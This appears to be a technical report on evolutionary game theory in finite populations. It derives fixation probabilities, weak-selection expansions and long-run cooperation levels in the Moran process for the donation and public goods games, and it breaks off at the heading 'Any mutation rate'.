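# Cooperation under weak selection in the Moran process: fixation, long-run levels and the comparison of incentive schemes

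## What are the Moran process, the two games and weak selection?

The Moran process is a mathematical model of a fixed-size population in which members copy one another one at a time, and successful members are copied slightly more often. The statistician Patrick Moran proposed it in 1958 to describe how variants of a gene spread through a finite population through selection and chance. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues made each member's chance of reproducing depend on its payoff in a game against the others. The model has since become a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread when the success of each depends on what others do.

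Much of that work concerns cooperation. A cooperator pays a cost so that others benefit. A defector accepts the benefits and pays nothing, so it earns more than a cooperator in the same population. In an infinitely large population the usual equations are deterministic, and cooperators die out. In a population of fifty, chance also matters, and higher earnings make defectors more likely to spread but don't guarantee it. Cooperators sometimes take over by luck, and if new ones keep appearing, their long-run share is above zero. As long as payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, there are fairly simple answers to how large that share is and how much a reward for cooperators or a punishment for defectors would raise it.

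*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) describes two ways to interpret the mathematics. Strategies can be inherited, so that success means having offspring, or learned, so that success means being imitated. Research on institutions that reward and punish uses the second interpretation, so the description below is in terms of players and copying.

### One step of the process

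In a population of N players, i cooperate and N − i defect. Each cooperator has fitness f_C and each defector has fitness f_D. Fitness here is only a weight in a lottery. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, compare the lottery to a roulette wheel on which each player owns one field, with larger fields for fitter players.

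Each step consists of two draws. A spin of the wheel picks the player to copy. A second draw, in which all N players have the same chance, picks the player whom the copy replaces. The number of cooperators rises by one only if the wheel picks a cooperator and the second draw a defector, which happens with probability

T⁺ = [i f_C / (i f_C + (N − i) f_D)] × (N − i)/N.

It falls by one in the opposite case, with probability

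T⁻ = [(N − i) f_D / (i f_C + (N − i) f_D)] × i/N.

In all other cases a player gives way to a copy of its own kind and nothing changes. Dividing the second expression by the first removes almost everything:

T⁻/T⁺ = f_D/f_C.

The numbers of cooperators and defectors affect how often the population changes, but the ratio of the probability of a downward step to that of an upward step depends only on the two fitnesses. Most of the later results follow from this ratio.

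If all players have the same fitness, the ratio is one and the population undergoes neutral drift. At each step, the number of cooperators i is equally likely to rise or fall by one, each with probability i(N − i)/N². With 10 cooperators among 50 players that probability is 0.16, so about two steps in three leave the number unchanged. With a single cooperator it is just under 0.02. Eventually the number reaches 0 or N, and without mutation it stays there. By symmetry, each of the original players is equally likely to have its copies fill the population, so a single newcomer's fixation probability under neutral drift is 1/N.

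Mutation prevents the population from settling permanently on one strategy. With probability u, the new player adopts cooperation or defection at random instead of the strategy of the player it copies. In a population of defectors, a cooperator therefore appears with probability u/2 per step. The population has a long-run average share of cooperators, which is one half under neutral drift. Authors define the mutation rate either as the probability of adopting a random strategy or as the probability of switching to the other strategy. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) uses the first definition in one model and the second in the next. A random choice returns the old strategy half the time, so a probability of 0.01 of switching to the other strategy corresponds to u = 0.02.

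### The donation game

The fitnesses come from a game. In the donation game, a cooperator gives its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is larger than c. A defector does nothing. Two cooperators therefore earn b − c each and two defectors earn nothing, while a cooperator who meets a defector loses c and the defector gains b. Switching from defection to cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the partner does, a property that game theorists call "equal gains from switching".

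In a well-mixed population every player is equally likely to meet every other. A cooperator has N − 1 possible partners, of whom i − 1 cooperate. A defector also has N − 1 possible partners, but i of them cooperate. The average payoffs are

π_C = (i − 1)b/(N − 1) − c and π_D = ib/(N − 1),

and subtracting the second from the first gives the payoff gap,

δ = −(c + b/(N − 1)).

The term b/(N − 1) in this expression arises because no player can receive its own gift. A defector can receive gifts from all i cooperators, but a cooperator can receive them only from the other i − 1, which lowers its average payoff by b/(N − 1) relative to a defector's. Antal and colleagues confirm the origin of such terms by letting players interact with themselves, which removes the correction for finite size. In the donation game, the payoff gap would then be −c.

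With b = 2 and c = 1, the gap in a population of 50 is −(1 + 2/49) = −51/49, or about −1.04. In a population of 1,000 it is about −1.002, so the correction hardly matters. In a population of two it is −3, because the whole gift goes to the cooperator's only competitor. Nowak and colleagues use the same effect to explain why very small populations make it hard for cooperation to start.

### The public goods game

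The second game is played in groups of n players drawn at random from the N in the population. Each cooperator in the group contributes c to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r, where 1 < r < n, and all n members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. Each contribution therefore returns rc/n to every member, including the contributor. The contributor gets back less than c because r is smaller than n, but the group as a whole gets back more than c because r is larger than 1.

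Consider a player whose group contains k cooperators besides the player. A defector in that position earns krc/n and a cooperator earns (k + 1)rc/n − c. The number k varies from one draw to the next, but both payoffs rise in a straight line with k, so only its average matters. The n − 1 other members come from the N − 1 other players. For a cooperator, the average of k is therefore (n − 1)(i − 1)/(N − 1), and for a defector it is (n − 1)i/(N − 1). Hence

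π_C = (rc/n) × [1 + (n − 1)(i − 1)/(N − 1)] − c and π_D = (rc/n) × (n − 1)i/(N − 1).

The terms with i cancel again in the difference, which simplifies to

δ = −c(1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1))).

*Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) derives both gaps in this form. When n = N, the whole population forms a single group and everyone receives the same share of the pool. Cooperators and defectors then differ only in the payment, and the formula gives −c, as it should. For N = 50, n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the fraction r(N − n)/(n(N − 1)) is 135/245, or 27/49, and the gap is −22/49, about −0.45.

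Both games have a constant gap, and in terms of average payoffs the linear public goods game is a donation game in which the giver divides the gift among several people. A contributor pays c and recovers rc/n, so cooperation has a net cost of c(1 − r/n). The other n − 1 members receive rc/n each, a total gift of rc(n − 1)/n. Substituting the net cost for c and the total gift for b in the donation game's formula gives exactly the gap of the public goods game. In the worked case the net cost is 0.4 and the gift is 2.4, and −(0.4 + 2.4/49) is again −22/49. The restrictions on r also carry over, since r < n means that the net cost is positive and r > 1 means that the gift exceeds it.

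*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equivalence to prove its theorems for both games at once. A single symbol represents what one cooperator adds to a defector's average payoff, which is b/(N − 1) in the donation game and rc(n − 1)/(n(N − 1)) in the public goods game. In both games, this is the cooperator's total gift divided equally among the other N − 1 players.

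| | Donation game (N = 50, b = 2, c = 1) | Public goods game (N = 50, n = 5, r = 3, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of cooperating | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total gift to others | 2 | 2.4 |
| Payoff gap δ | −51/49 ≈ −1.04 | −22/49 ≈ −0.45 |
| Payoff per player if all cooperate | 1 | 2 |

The equivalence depends on the pool's value rising linearly with the number of contributions. If the third contribution were worth more than the first, the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors would change with the number of cooperators, and the argument would fail.

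### From payoff to fitness

Payoffs cannot serve as lottery weights directly, since they may be negative. The map that Nowak and colleagues chose mixes the payoff with a background fitness of one:

fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff.

The number w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the game counts. This linear map has a limited range. A lone cooperator in the donation game above earns −1 and so has fitness 1 − 2w, which turns negative once w exceeds one half. Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak (2008), in *Analytical Results for Individual and Group Selection of Any Intensity*, avoid the difficulty with an exponential map,

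fitness = exp(β × payoff),

which is positive for any payoff and any selection strength β. At β = 0 everyone has fitness one and drift is neutral.

The exponential map also gives a simpler ratio of downward to upward step probabilities. Dividing one exponential by another leaves only the payoff difference δ in the exponent, so T⁻/T⁺ = exp(−βδ) exactly. Under the linear map, the ratio depends on the payoffs themselves as well as their difference. In the donation game with w = 0.1, it is 1.130 when there is one cooperator and 1.105 when there are 49. The exponential map with β = 0.1 gives 1.110 for any number of cooperators. As w and β shrink, the linear ratio approaches 1 − wδ and the exponential ratio approaches 1 − βδ, so the two maps nearly agree when w = β.

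*Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) writes the payoff gap in a general two-player game as a linear function of i, so selection may favour a strategy when it is common and oppose it when it is rare. In the donation game the slope of that function is zero, and the gap δ is constant. Under the exponential map, the number of cooperators therefore performs a random walk with the same bias everywhere, and the probabilities of ending with all cooperators or all defectors have exact formulas for any β. Traulsen and Hauert note that such a game has the same fixation probabilities as a contest between two types of fixed fitness. A cooperator then behaves like a mutant whose fitness is always exp(βδ) times that of a defector. Average payoffs still depend on i, since everyone earns more when there are more cooperators, and this makes the situation a dilemma.

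### What "weak" means

Selection is weak when payoffs disturb neutral drift so little that a first-order expansion in β describes the result. A small β does not guarantee this. In the donation game with β = 0.01 and 10 cooperators among 50 players, the chance of gaining a cooperator in one step is 0.1587 and the chance of losing one is 0.1603, about one per cent higher. But a lone cooperator's strategy must pass through all 49 mixed states before it takes over. The ratios of the chance of loss to the chance of gain, multiplied over those states, come to about 1.67, which is no longer a small disturbance. With β = 0.001 the product is 1.05, but in a population of 5,000 the same β gives about 149.

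Selection is weak when β × N × |δ| is far below one, where |δ| is the size of the gap. In the 50-player examples this product is 0.52 for β = 0.01 and 0.052 for β = 0.001; in the population of 5,000 it is about 5. Wu and colleagues state the condition as Nβ much smaller than one, and Hindersin and colleagues add that selection is strong when Nβ is much larger than one. Both versions assume payoffs of ordinary size. The gap belongs in the condition because the units of payoff are arbitrary, so a value of β means little unless the payoffs are known. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, a 2008 paper on a related copying rule, points out that multiplying all payoffs by a factor has the same effect as multiplying β by it, while adding a constant to all payoffs has no effect.

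Sample and Allen (2016) show in *The limits of weak selection and large population size* that results can depend on whether selection becomes weak before or after the population becomes large, so leaving the order unstated makes a result ambiguous. In their simplest example, a mutant with constant fitness 1 + s appears among residents with fitness 1. If s shrinks first, the mutant's chance of taking over is about 1/N + s/2. If N grows first, the chance is about s for an advantageous mutant and zero for any other. For s = 0.001 and N = 100, the first formula gives 0.0105, which is correct to three figures. For the same s in a population of a million, it gives 0.0005, half the true value. First-order results for cooperation assume that s shrinks first, and they do not become more accurate as the population grows.

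*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* offers two readings of what weak selection means in practice. The stakes of the game may be small, or the game may be one of many influences on a player's success. The second reading seems more useful for human behaviour, since people rarely choose whom to imitate based on a single kind of interaction.

### The Fermi rule

Most papers on institutional incentives, those of Duong and Han and of Nguyen and colleagues among them, do not use the Moran step. They use a pairwise comparison. Two players come up at random, a learner and a model, and the learner adopts the model's strategy with probability

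1/(1 + exp(−β × (model's payoff − learner's payoff))).

This probability is one half when payoffs are equal. It rises towards one as the role model's payoff advantage grows and falls towards zero as the role model falls further behind, but it never reaches zero, so a player occasionally copies someone who is doing worse. The formula is the Fermi function of statistical physics, with β corresponding to an inverse temperature. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used it to cover the range from pure drift to strict imitation of the better player in one model of a finite population.

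The number of cooperators rises when the learner is a defector, the model is a cooperator and the learner copies. This gives

T⁺ = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) / (1 + exp(−βδ)),

and T⁻ is the same expression with exp(βδ) in place of exp(−βδ). The ratio T⁻/T⁺ is once more exp(−βδ), the very ratio of the Moran process with exponential fitness. Since fixation probabilities depend on the steps only through this ratio, the two rules give the same ones, and results on incentives under the Fermi rule can stand beside results from the Moran process.

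The processes are not identical, however. With 10 cooperators among 50 players and β = 0, the number of cooperators rises in one step with probability 0.08 under the Fermi rule and 0.16 under the Moran process, because half of the Fermi rule's comparisons end without copying. The rules also describe different situations, as *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) explains. In the Moran process, births depend on fitness and deaths are random, whereas pairwise comparison describes cultural learning.

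### A warning about symbols

The literature has no common notation. This report always uses δ for the payoff gap and β for the selection strength, except in the linear map, where the selection strength is w. *Impact of migration on the multi-strategy selection in finite group-structured populations* uses δ for selection strength. Nowak and colleagues use w for selection strength and β for a combination of payoffs. Duong and Han use b for both the benefit in the donation game and the efficiency of a punishment.

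The same symbol can also have a different scale in different papers. The 2006 paper by Traulsen and colleagues sums each player's payoffs over all N − 1 games instead of averaging them, so its β has N − 1 times the effect. Its Prisoner's Dilemma is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 added to every payoff, in a population of 20. The smallest β it considers there is 0.01, which it calls very weak selection. At this β, the payoff gap summed over 19 games is −21, and β × N × |δ| is 4.2.

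## How likely is one cooperator, or one defector, to take over?

The fixation probability of a cooperator, ρ_C, is the chance that a population starting with one cooperator and N − 1 defectors ends in full cooperation when there is no mutation. The fixation probability of a defector, ρ_D, is the chance that one defector takes over from N − 1 cooperators, also without mutation. The derivation below follows Traulsen and Hauert and holds for any birth-death chain, a process in which the number of cooperators changes by at most one at a time.

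### The fixation formula

Let φ(i) be the chance that cooperators eventually fill the population when there are now i of them. At the two ends there is nothing left to decide, so φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. Anywhere in between, the next step leads to i − 1 with probability T⁻, to i + 1 with probability T⁺, and otherwise back to i. The chance of takeover from i is therefore an average of the chances from those three places:

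φ(i) = T⁻ φ(i − 1) + (1 − T⁻ − T⁺) φ(i) + T⁺ φ(i + 1).

Write γ_i for the ratio T⁻/T⁺ when there are i cooperators. Rearranging the equation gives

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ_i × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)].

Each additional cooperator thus improves the chance of takeover by γ_i times as much as the previous one did. The first cooperator raises the chance from zero to φ(1), which is ρ_C. The second adds γ_1 ρ_C, the third adds γ_1 γ_2 ρ_C, and the last adds ρ_C times the product of all N − 1 ratios. These N increments lead from zero to one, so they sum to one, and

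ρ_C = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} Π_{i=1}^{k} γ_i).

When β = 0, every ratio is 1, so the denominator is 1 + (N − 1) = N. This gives ρ_C = 1/N, the same value derived from symmetry for neutral drift.

The last increment is also the answer for a defector. One defector takes over from N − 1 cooperators exactly when those N − 1 cooperators fail, which has probability 1 − φ(N − 1). Hence

ρ_D = ρ_C × γ_1 γ_2 ⋯ γ_{N−1}.

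In a population of three playing the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.1, the payoff gap is −2 and both ratios are exp(0.2), or about 1.22. The three increments are 0.269, 0.329 and 0.402. One cooperator among two defectors therefore takes over with probability 0.269, and one defector among two cooperators with probability 0.402. Under neutral drift both probabilities would be one third.

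### The first-order expansion

Both games have a constant gap δ, so under exponential fitness every ratio is exp(−βδ). The denominator is then a geometric series, and summing it gives

ρ_C = (1 − exp(−βδ)) / (1 − exp(−Nβδ)).

This is exact for any selection strength, provided that δ is not zero. When selection is weak, a product of k ratios is close to 1 − kβδ. Adding these terms from k = 0 to k = N − 1 gives N − βδN(N − 1)/2 for the denominator, and to first order in β

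Nρ_C ≈ 1 + β(N − 1)δ/2 and Nρ_D ≈ 1 − β(N − 1)δ/2.

The two results mirror each other because a defector's advantage over a cooperator is −δ. Multiplying a fixation probability by N makes its neutral value one, so populations of different sizes are easy to compare. Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, note that weak-selection results such as these hold for both linear and exponential fitness.

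Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, give the expansion for a gap that may vary with the number of cooperators. In the present notation, with δ_i for the gap when there are i cooperators, it is

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) × Σ_{i=1}^{N−1} (N − i) δ_i.

The weight N − i arises because the ratio γ_i occurs in N − i of the products in the fixation formula. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over therefore depends most on the gap when cooperators are rare. For a lone defector the weight is i, which gives the most influence to the gap when defectors are rare. If the gap is constant, only the sum of the weights matters, and this is N(N − 1)/2 in both cases, hence the factor (N − 1)/2 above. If the gap changes linearly with i, its average under the weights N − i equals the gap at i = (N + 1)/3, which gives the "one-third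 law" of evolutionary game theory.

Pires and Broom also compare six versions of the copying step. Four of them have exactly the same fixation probabilities in a well-mixed population. In one of the other two, a random player leaves first and the rest compete by fitness to replace it. If the departing player cannot be its own replacement, Pires and Broom's correction multiplies the first-order term by (N − 2)/(N − 1). For N = 50 that is 48/49, so the effect of selection shrinks by about two per cent and keeps its sign.

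### The donation game

With δ = −(c + b/(N − 1)), the expansion becomes

Nρ_C ≈ 1 − β[(N − 1)c + b]/2 and Nρ_D ≈ 1 + β[(N − 1)c + b]/2.

Both the cost and the benefit reduce a cooperator's chance of taking over, but the cost has N − 1 times the weight. Because a cooperator doesn't receive the benefit it gives, a larger benefit makes cooperation slightly less likely to spread.

An older result provides a check. Nowak and colleagues derived a weak-selection formula for any two-player game with two strategies. Let CC be a cooperator's payoff against a cooperator, CD its payoff against a defector, and DC and DD the corresponding payoffs of a defector. Their formula is

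Nρ_C ≈ 1 / [1 − (w/6)(AN − B)],

with A = CC + 2CD − DC − 2DD and B = 2CC + CD + DC − 4DD. In the donation game the four payoffs are b − c, −c, b and 0, so A = −3c and B = 3(b − c). Then AN − B = −3[(N − 1)c + b], and the formula becomes 1/(1 + w[(N − 1)c + b]/2). To first order this is the expression above, with w in place of β.

For N = 50, b = 2 and c = 1, the term in square brackets equals 51. The table compares the expansion with the exact formula at three selection strengths.

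| β | Nρ_C, first order | Nρ_C, exact | Nρ_D, first order | Nρ_D, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9745 | 0.9747 | 1.0255 | 1.0257 |
| 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.766 | 1.255 | 1.276 |
| 0.1 | −1.55 | 0.030 | 3.55 | 4.97 |

The expansion's error is about 0.0002 at β = 0.001 and about 0.02 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 the expansion gives a negative probability, because β × N × |δ| is then 5.2, too large for the expansion to be accurate.

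At β = 0.001, about 195 of 10,000 trials that start with one cooperator among 49 defectors would end with only cooperators. Of 10,000 that start with one defector among 49 cooperators, about 205 would end with only defectors. Neutral drift would give 200 takeovers in either case. Cooperators earn about one unit of payoff less than defectors at every stage of every trial, yet they take over almost as often as players with no disadvantage. Under weak selection, nearly every individual outcome is due to chance, and the effect of the payoff gap is visible only in averages over many trials.

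The product Nρ can also be read as a speed. Suppose the mutation rate u is 0.00001. A cooperator then appears in a population of 50 defectors about once in 200,000 steps. According to *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, a takeover under neutral drift lasts roughly N² steps, here 2,500, so one mutant's descendants have almost always taken over or died out before the next mutant appears. Under neutral drift, the average wait for the arrival of a cooperator whose descendants take over is 10 million steps. With β = 0.001 this wait is about 10.26 million steps, and the corresponding wait for a defector in a population of cooperators is about 9.75 million. The ratio of these two waits determines the long-run level of cooperation.

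### The public goods game

The expansion requires only a constant gap, so it applies unchanged to groups. Inserting the gap of the public goods game gives

Nρ_C ≈ 1 − (βc/2) × [N − 1 − r(N − n)/n],

and the same expression with a plus sign for a defector. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* contains this result as a special case of a game in which r varies with the number of contributors. For N = 50, n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.001, the square bracket is 49 − 27 = 22. A cooperator then has Nρ_C of about 0.989, and a defector has Nρ_D of about 1.011. Selection against cooperators is less than half as strong as in the donation game, in proportion to the smaller payoff gap.

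Selection favours a cooperator, in the sense that ρ_C exceeds 1/N, when the bracket is negative. That happens when r is larger than

r* = n(N − 1)/(N − n).

For groups of five in a population of 50, this is 245/45, or about 5.44. It lies outside the range 1 < r < n in which the game is a dilemma, so selection always opposes cooperators within the dilemma. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* gives the condition with an extra factor n. This is a misprint, since the condition follows from the formula for ρ_C, which does not produce that factor.

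The threshold r* is higher than n, the value at which a contributor gets back exactly what it put in, because the process depends on how a contributor fares compared with others, and its contribution also gives rc/n to each of the n − 1 other members of the group. The contributor's own return of rc/n is therefore an advantage only over players outside the group. Another player chosen at random is outside the group with probability (N − n)/(N − 1), so the average advantage is (rc/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1). Selection favours contributing when this exceeds the cost c, which gives r* again. In the example, 45 of the 49 other players are outside the group, so r must exceed 49/45 times n.

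Between r = 5 and r = 5.44, a player gains by contributing, but selection still favours defectors. At r = 5.2, a player who switches to contributing gains 0.04c, whatever the others do, but the switch raises the average payoff of the other 49 players by about 0.085c. Contributors therefore end up about 0.045c behind defectors. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* describes withholding a contribution in such cases as spite, because the defector forgoes a gain and deprives the others of a larger one.

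Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, find the same factor (N − n)/(N − 1) in games where players choose how much to contribute. The factor multiplies the marginal benefit of a contribution, and the product is compared with the marginal cost. In the linear game, the marginal benefit is r/n per unit contributed and the marginal cost is one, which gives the same threshold.

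The threshold rises steeply as groups grow relative to the population.

| Group size n (N = 50) | Threshold r* | r*/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 5.44 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 49 | 1.96 |
| 40 | 196 | 4.9 |
| 49 | 2,401 | 49 |
| 50 | none | none |

If the whole population forms one group, a contributor's payoff is c lower than a non-contributor's, whatever the value of r. This is true even when r is above N, where each player would raise their own payoff by contributing.

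Wang and Su (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Public goods games on any population structure*, using a model in which each player hosts a group made up of itself and its neighbours on a network. They computed the critical r for all 12,111 connected networks with three to eight members. Some value of r was high enough on every network except the fully connected ones, where every group contains everybody. Their explanation is that players in such models copy higher earners rather than working out what would benefit themselves.

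Under weak selection, a lone cooperator can take over a population that plays as one group. With N = 50, c = 1 and β = 0.001, a gap of −1 gives Nρ_C of about 0.976, so the cooperator takes over in nearly two per cent of cases. Molina and Earn's claim that such a population would inevitably evolve to defection is too strong under weak selection.

### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

In the classical theory of infinite populations, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a very small share of mutants cannot spread once everyone else uses it. Rare mutants with a lower payoff always die out there, so the payoff at low numbers settles the question. In a finite population they may survive long enough to become common, and their payoff may be better once they are. Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed two conditions. A strategy is evolutionarily stable in a population of size N, or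 an ESS_N, if

- selection opposes invasion, meaning that a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents, and
- selection opposes replacement, meaning that the mutant's fixation probability is below 1/N.

If there are several possible mutant strategies, both conditions must hold against each of them.

Selection can oppose a strategy's invasion but still favour its fixation. One example in the 2004 paper is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then repeats the partner's last move. Suppose that it competes with constant defection in a population of four, over ten rounds. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A lone tit-for-tat player has an average payoff of 9 and the defectors about 11.3, so selection opposes its invasion. Two tit-for-tat players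 average about 3.3 more than the defectors, and three average 9 more. The weights in Pires and Broom's expansion are 3, 2 and 1 for these three states, so the weighted sum of the gaps is −7 + 6.7 + 9, or about 8.7. Because the sum is positive, ρ exceeds 1/4 under weak selection, and defection is not an ESS_N. Nowak and colleagues calculate that in a population of four, ρ exceeds 1/4 only if there are more than 6.75 rounds.

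In the donation game the gap is negative in every state, and both conditions reduce to δ < 0. Defection is therefore an ESS_N for every population size and every positive b and c. This does not depend on weak selection, since every ratio γ_i in the exact formula is above one and ρ_C is below 1/N for any positive β. Cooperation fails both conditions, because a lone defector earns more than the cooperators around it and has a fixation probability above 1/N. In the public goods game, defection is an ESS_N whenever r is below r*, which includes the whole range of the dilemma, and cooperation is the ESS_N above r*. If the population plays as one group, defection is an ESS_N for every r.

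*Fixation in large populations* (2014) describes the definition as widely accepted, although Schaffer and others had proposed alternatives earlier. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) still builds on it. The main complication is that the second condition can depend on the copying rule. Molina and Earn show that for any population size there are games in which selection opposes the invasion of mutants very similar to the residents but favours their takeover. They also show that changing the copying rule can change which strategy is stable, however large the population. Neither problem arises with a constant gap, because the same strategy is ahead in every state. According to *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, the appropriate definition depends on the product of selection strength and population size. The finite-population definition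 matters when this product is small, and the classical one becomes appropriate as it grows.

### Beating 1/N and winning

An ESS_N can still be replaced: defection satisfies both conditions in the donation game, yet at β = 0.001 a lone cooperator replaces it about one time in 51. The benchmark 1/N measures whether payoffs help or harm a newcomer compared with pure chance, not whether the newcomer is likely to succeed, and in a population of any size a newcomer usually fails.

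A lone mutant is always close to extinction. Under neutral drift, the first change in numbers is equally likely to eliminate it or to produce a second copy. The chance of ever having m copies at once is 1/m, so only one mutant in ten reaches ten copies. Weak selection barely changes these odds. At β = 0.001 in the donation game, the first change eliminates a lone cooperator with probability 0.5003 and a lone defector with probability 0.4997.

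A public goods game with r = 6, groups of five and 50 players is above the threshold, so selection favours cooperators. At β = 0.001 and c = 1, Nρ_C is about 1.0025, but about 98 per cent of lone cooperators still disappear. Under much stronger selection (β = 0.1), a lone defector in the donation game is almost five times as likely to take over as a neutral newcomer, but it still fails in nine cases out of ten.

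Conversely, a strategy that selection opposes may be likely to win if it starts out common. Traulsen and Hauert extend the first-order result to any starting number of cooperators in the donation game:

φ(i) ≈ i/N − (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × (c + b/(N − 1)) × Nβ/2.

With N = 50, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.001, cooperators who start as half the population take over with probability 0.4935, compared with 0.5 under neutral drift. If 45 of the 50 players cooperate at the start, the probability is 0.898 instead of 0.9.

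## What share of the population cooperates in the long run?

Without mutation, the long-run share of cooperators has no single value. The population ends in full cooperation or full defection and stays there, and its starting point affects which it reaches. A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities for the possible states that a further step of the process leaves unchanged. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) points out that without mutation, any split of probability between full cooperation and full defection is stationary, such as 50:50 or 90:10. With any mutation, the population can leave both of these states, so there is only one stationary distribution and the starting point no longer matters in the long run. The stationary cooperation level p is the average share of cooperators in that distribution.

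### When mutation is rare

If mutants are rare enough, each mutant's descendants take over or die out before the next mutant appears. The population is then almost always uniform, and only its occasional switches matter. A cooperator appears among defectors with probability u/2 per step and takes over with probability ρ_C, so a defecting population switches to cooperation at a rate of uρ_C/2. A cooperating population switches to defection at a rate of uρ_D/2. In the long run, switches in the two directions must be equally frequent. If the population cooperates for a share p of the time, then

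p × uρ_D/2 = (1 − p) × uρ_C/2, and hence p = ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D).

The mutation rate cancels. The ratio ρ_D/ρ_C is the product of the N − 1 step ratios, which for a constant payoff gap is exp(−β(N − 1)δ). Therefore

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(N − 1)δ)) ≈ 1/2 + β(N − 1)δ/4.

The first expression holds for any selection strength, but the second holds only for weak selection. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) gives a first-order formula for any number of strategies, which reduces to the second expression when there are two strategies and the gap is constant.

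In the donation game, (N − 1)δ = −[(N − 1)c + b], which equals −51 for N = 50, b = 2 and c = 1. In the public goods game with n = 5 and r = 3, it is −22.

| β | Donation game, exact p | Donation game, first order | Public goods game, exact p | Public goods game, first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.4945 | 0.4945 |
| 0.01 | 0.375 | 0.373 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | −0.775 | 0.100 | −0.05 |

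At β = 0.01 in the donation game, the first-order formula for p is accurate to 0.003, although the first-order value of Nρ_C is off by 0.02. The expansion of p around one half has no second-order term because the second-order errors in ρ_C and ρ_D cancel in the ratio. At β = 0.1 the first-order values are meaningless.

The waiting times calculated earlier for β = 0.001 give the same result. They are about 10.26 million steps for a successful cooperator and 9.75 million for a successful defector, so the fraction of time spent in cooperation is 9.75/(9.75 + 10.26), or 0.487.

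The average p spans long periods of full cooperation and full defection, each lasting millions of steps, so the population almost never contains 49 per cent cooperators. A record of one population over a million steps would probably show a level of almost zero or almost one. Cooney and colleagues suggest that p is more usefully read as the chance of finding a given population in full cooperation at some distant time, or as the share of cooperating populations among many that evolve separately.

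Larger populations cooperate less when mutation is rare. At β = 0.001, b = 2 and c = 1, the long-run share of cooperators is 0.499 in a population of two, 0.487 in a population of 50, 0.269 in a population of 1,000 and 0.007 in a population of 5,000. Cooperators' payoff disadvantage is smaller in larger populations, but it acts in every state that mixes cooperators and defectors. A population of 5,000 has 4,999 such states, while a population of two has only one.

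### When the two-state picture is justified

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this shortcut gives the correct limit as mutation vanishes. Their result covers any copying process that meets a few conditions:

- Without mutation, the process never leaves a uniform state, and it eventually leaves every mixed state for good.
- The chance that one mutant appears in a uniform population is proportional to the mutation rate, and the chance that several appear at once is negligible in comparison.
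- The simplified process on the uniform states has only one stationary distribution.

The last condition holds if a lone mutant of either type has some chance of taking over, as it does in the Moran process at any finite selection strength. It also holds if only one of the two uniform states is impossible to escape. For example, if players copied only higher earners, a lone cooperator would never spread and p would be zero. McAvoy's (2015) *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* gives another proof and extends the result to other processes with a unique stationary distribution.

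Fudenberg and Imhof also point out that the ratio between the two mutation rates affects the limit, however small both rates are. In the donation game at β = 0.001, if defectors mutate into cooperators at twice the rate that cooperators mutate into defectors, the odds of cooperation double and p rises from 0.487 to 0.655. The neutral level of one half therefore depends on symmetric mutation, and under weak selection a modest mutation bias can outweigh the effect of the game.

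The theorem concerns the limit of small mutation rates and gives no threshold for how small the rate u must be. A rough threshold follows from how long a mutant's descendants remain in a mixed population before they die out or take over. Under neutral drift in the Moran process, this takes on average N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) steps, or 224 steps for N = 50. The average is far below the roughly 2,500 steps of a successful takeover because most mutants disappear almost at once. New mutants arise in a uniform population at a rate of u/2 per step, so the population is mixed for about 112u of the time. To keep that share below one per cent, u must be below about 0.00009.

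*How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) proves how low the mutation rate must be for the two-state approximation to be close to the true stationary distribution. The distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. For most games between two strategies, a mutation rate well below 1/(N ln N) keeps this distance small, where N is the population size. The exceptions are coexistence games, in which each strategy does better when it is rare. Selection then keeps the population mixed for very long periods, and the mutation rate must be below about exp(−N)/√N, which is roughly 3 × 10⁻²³ for 50 players. The donation game and the linear public goods game need only the 1/(N ln N) condition, because the same strategy has the higher payoff in every state.

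### Any mutation rate

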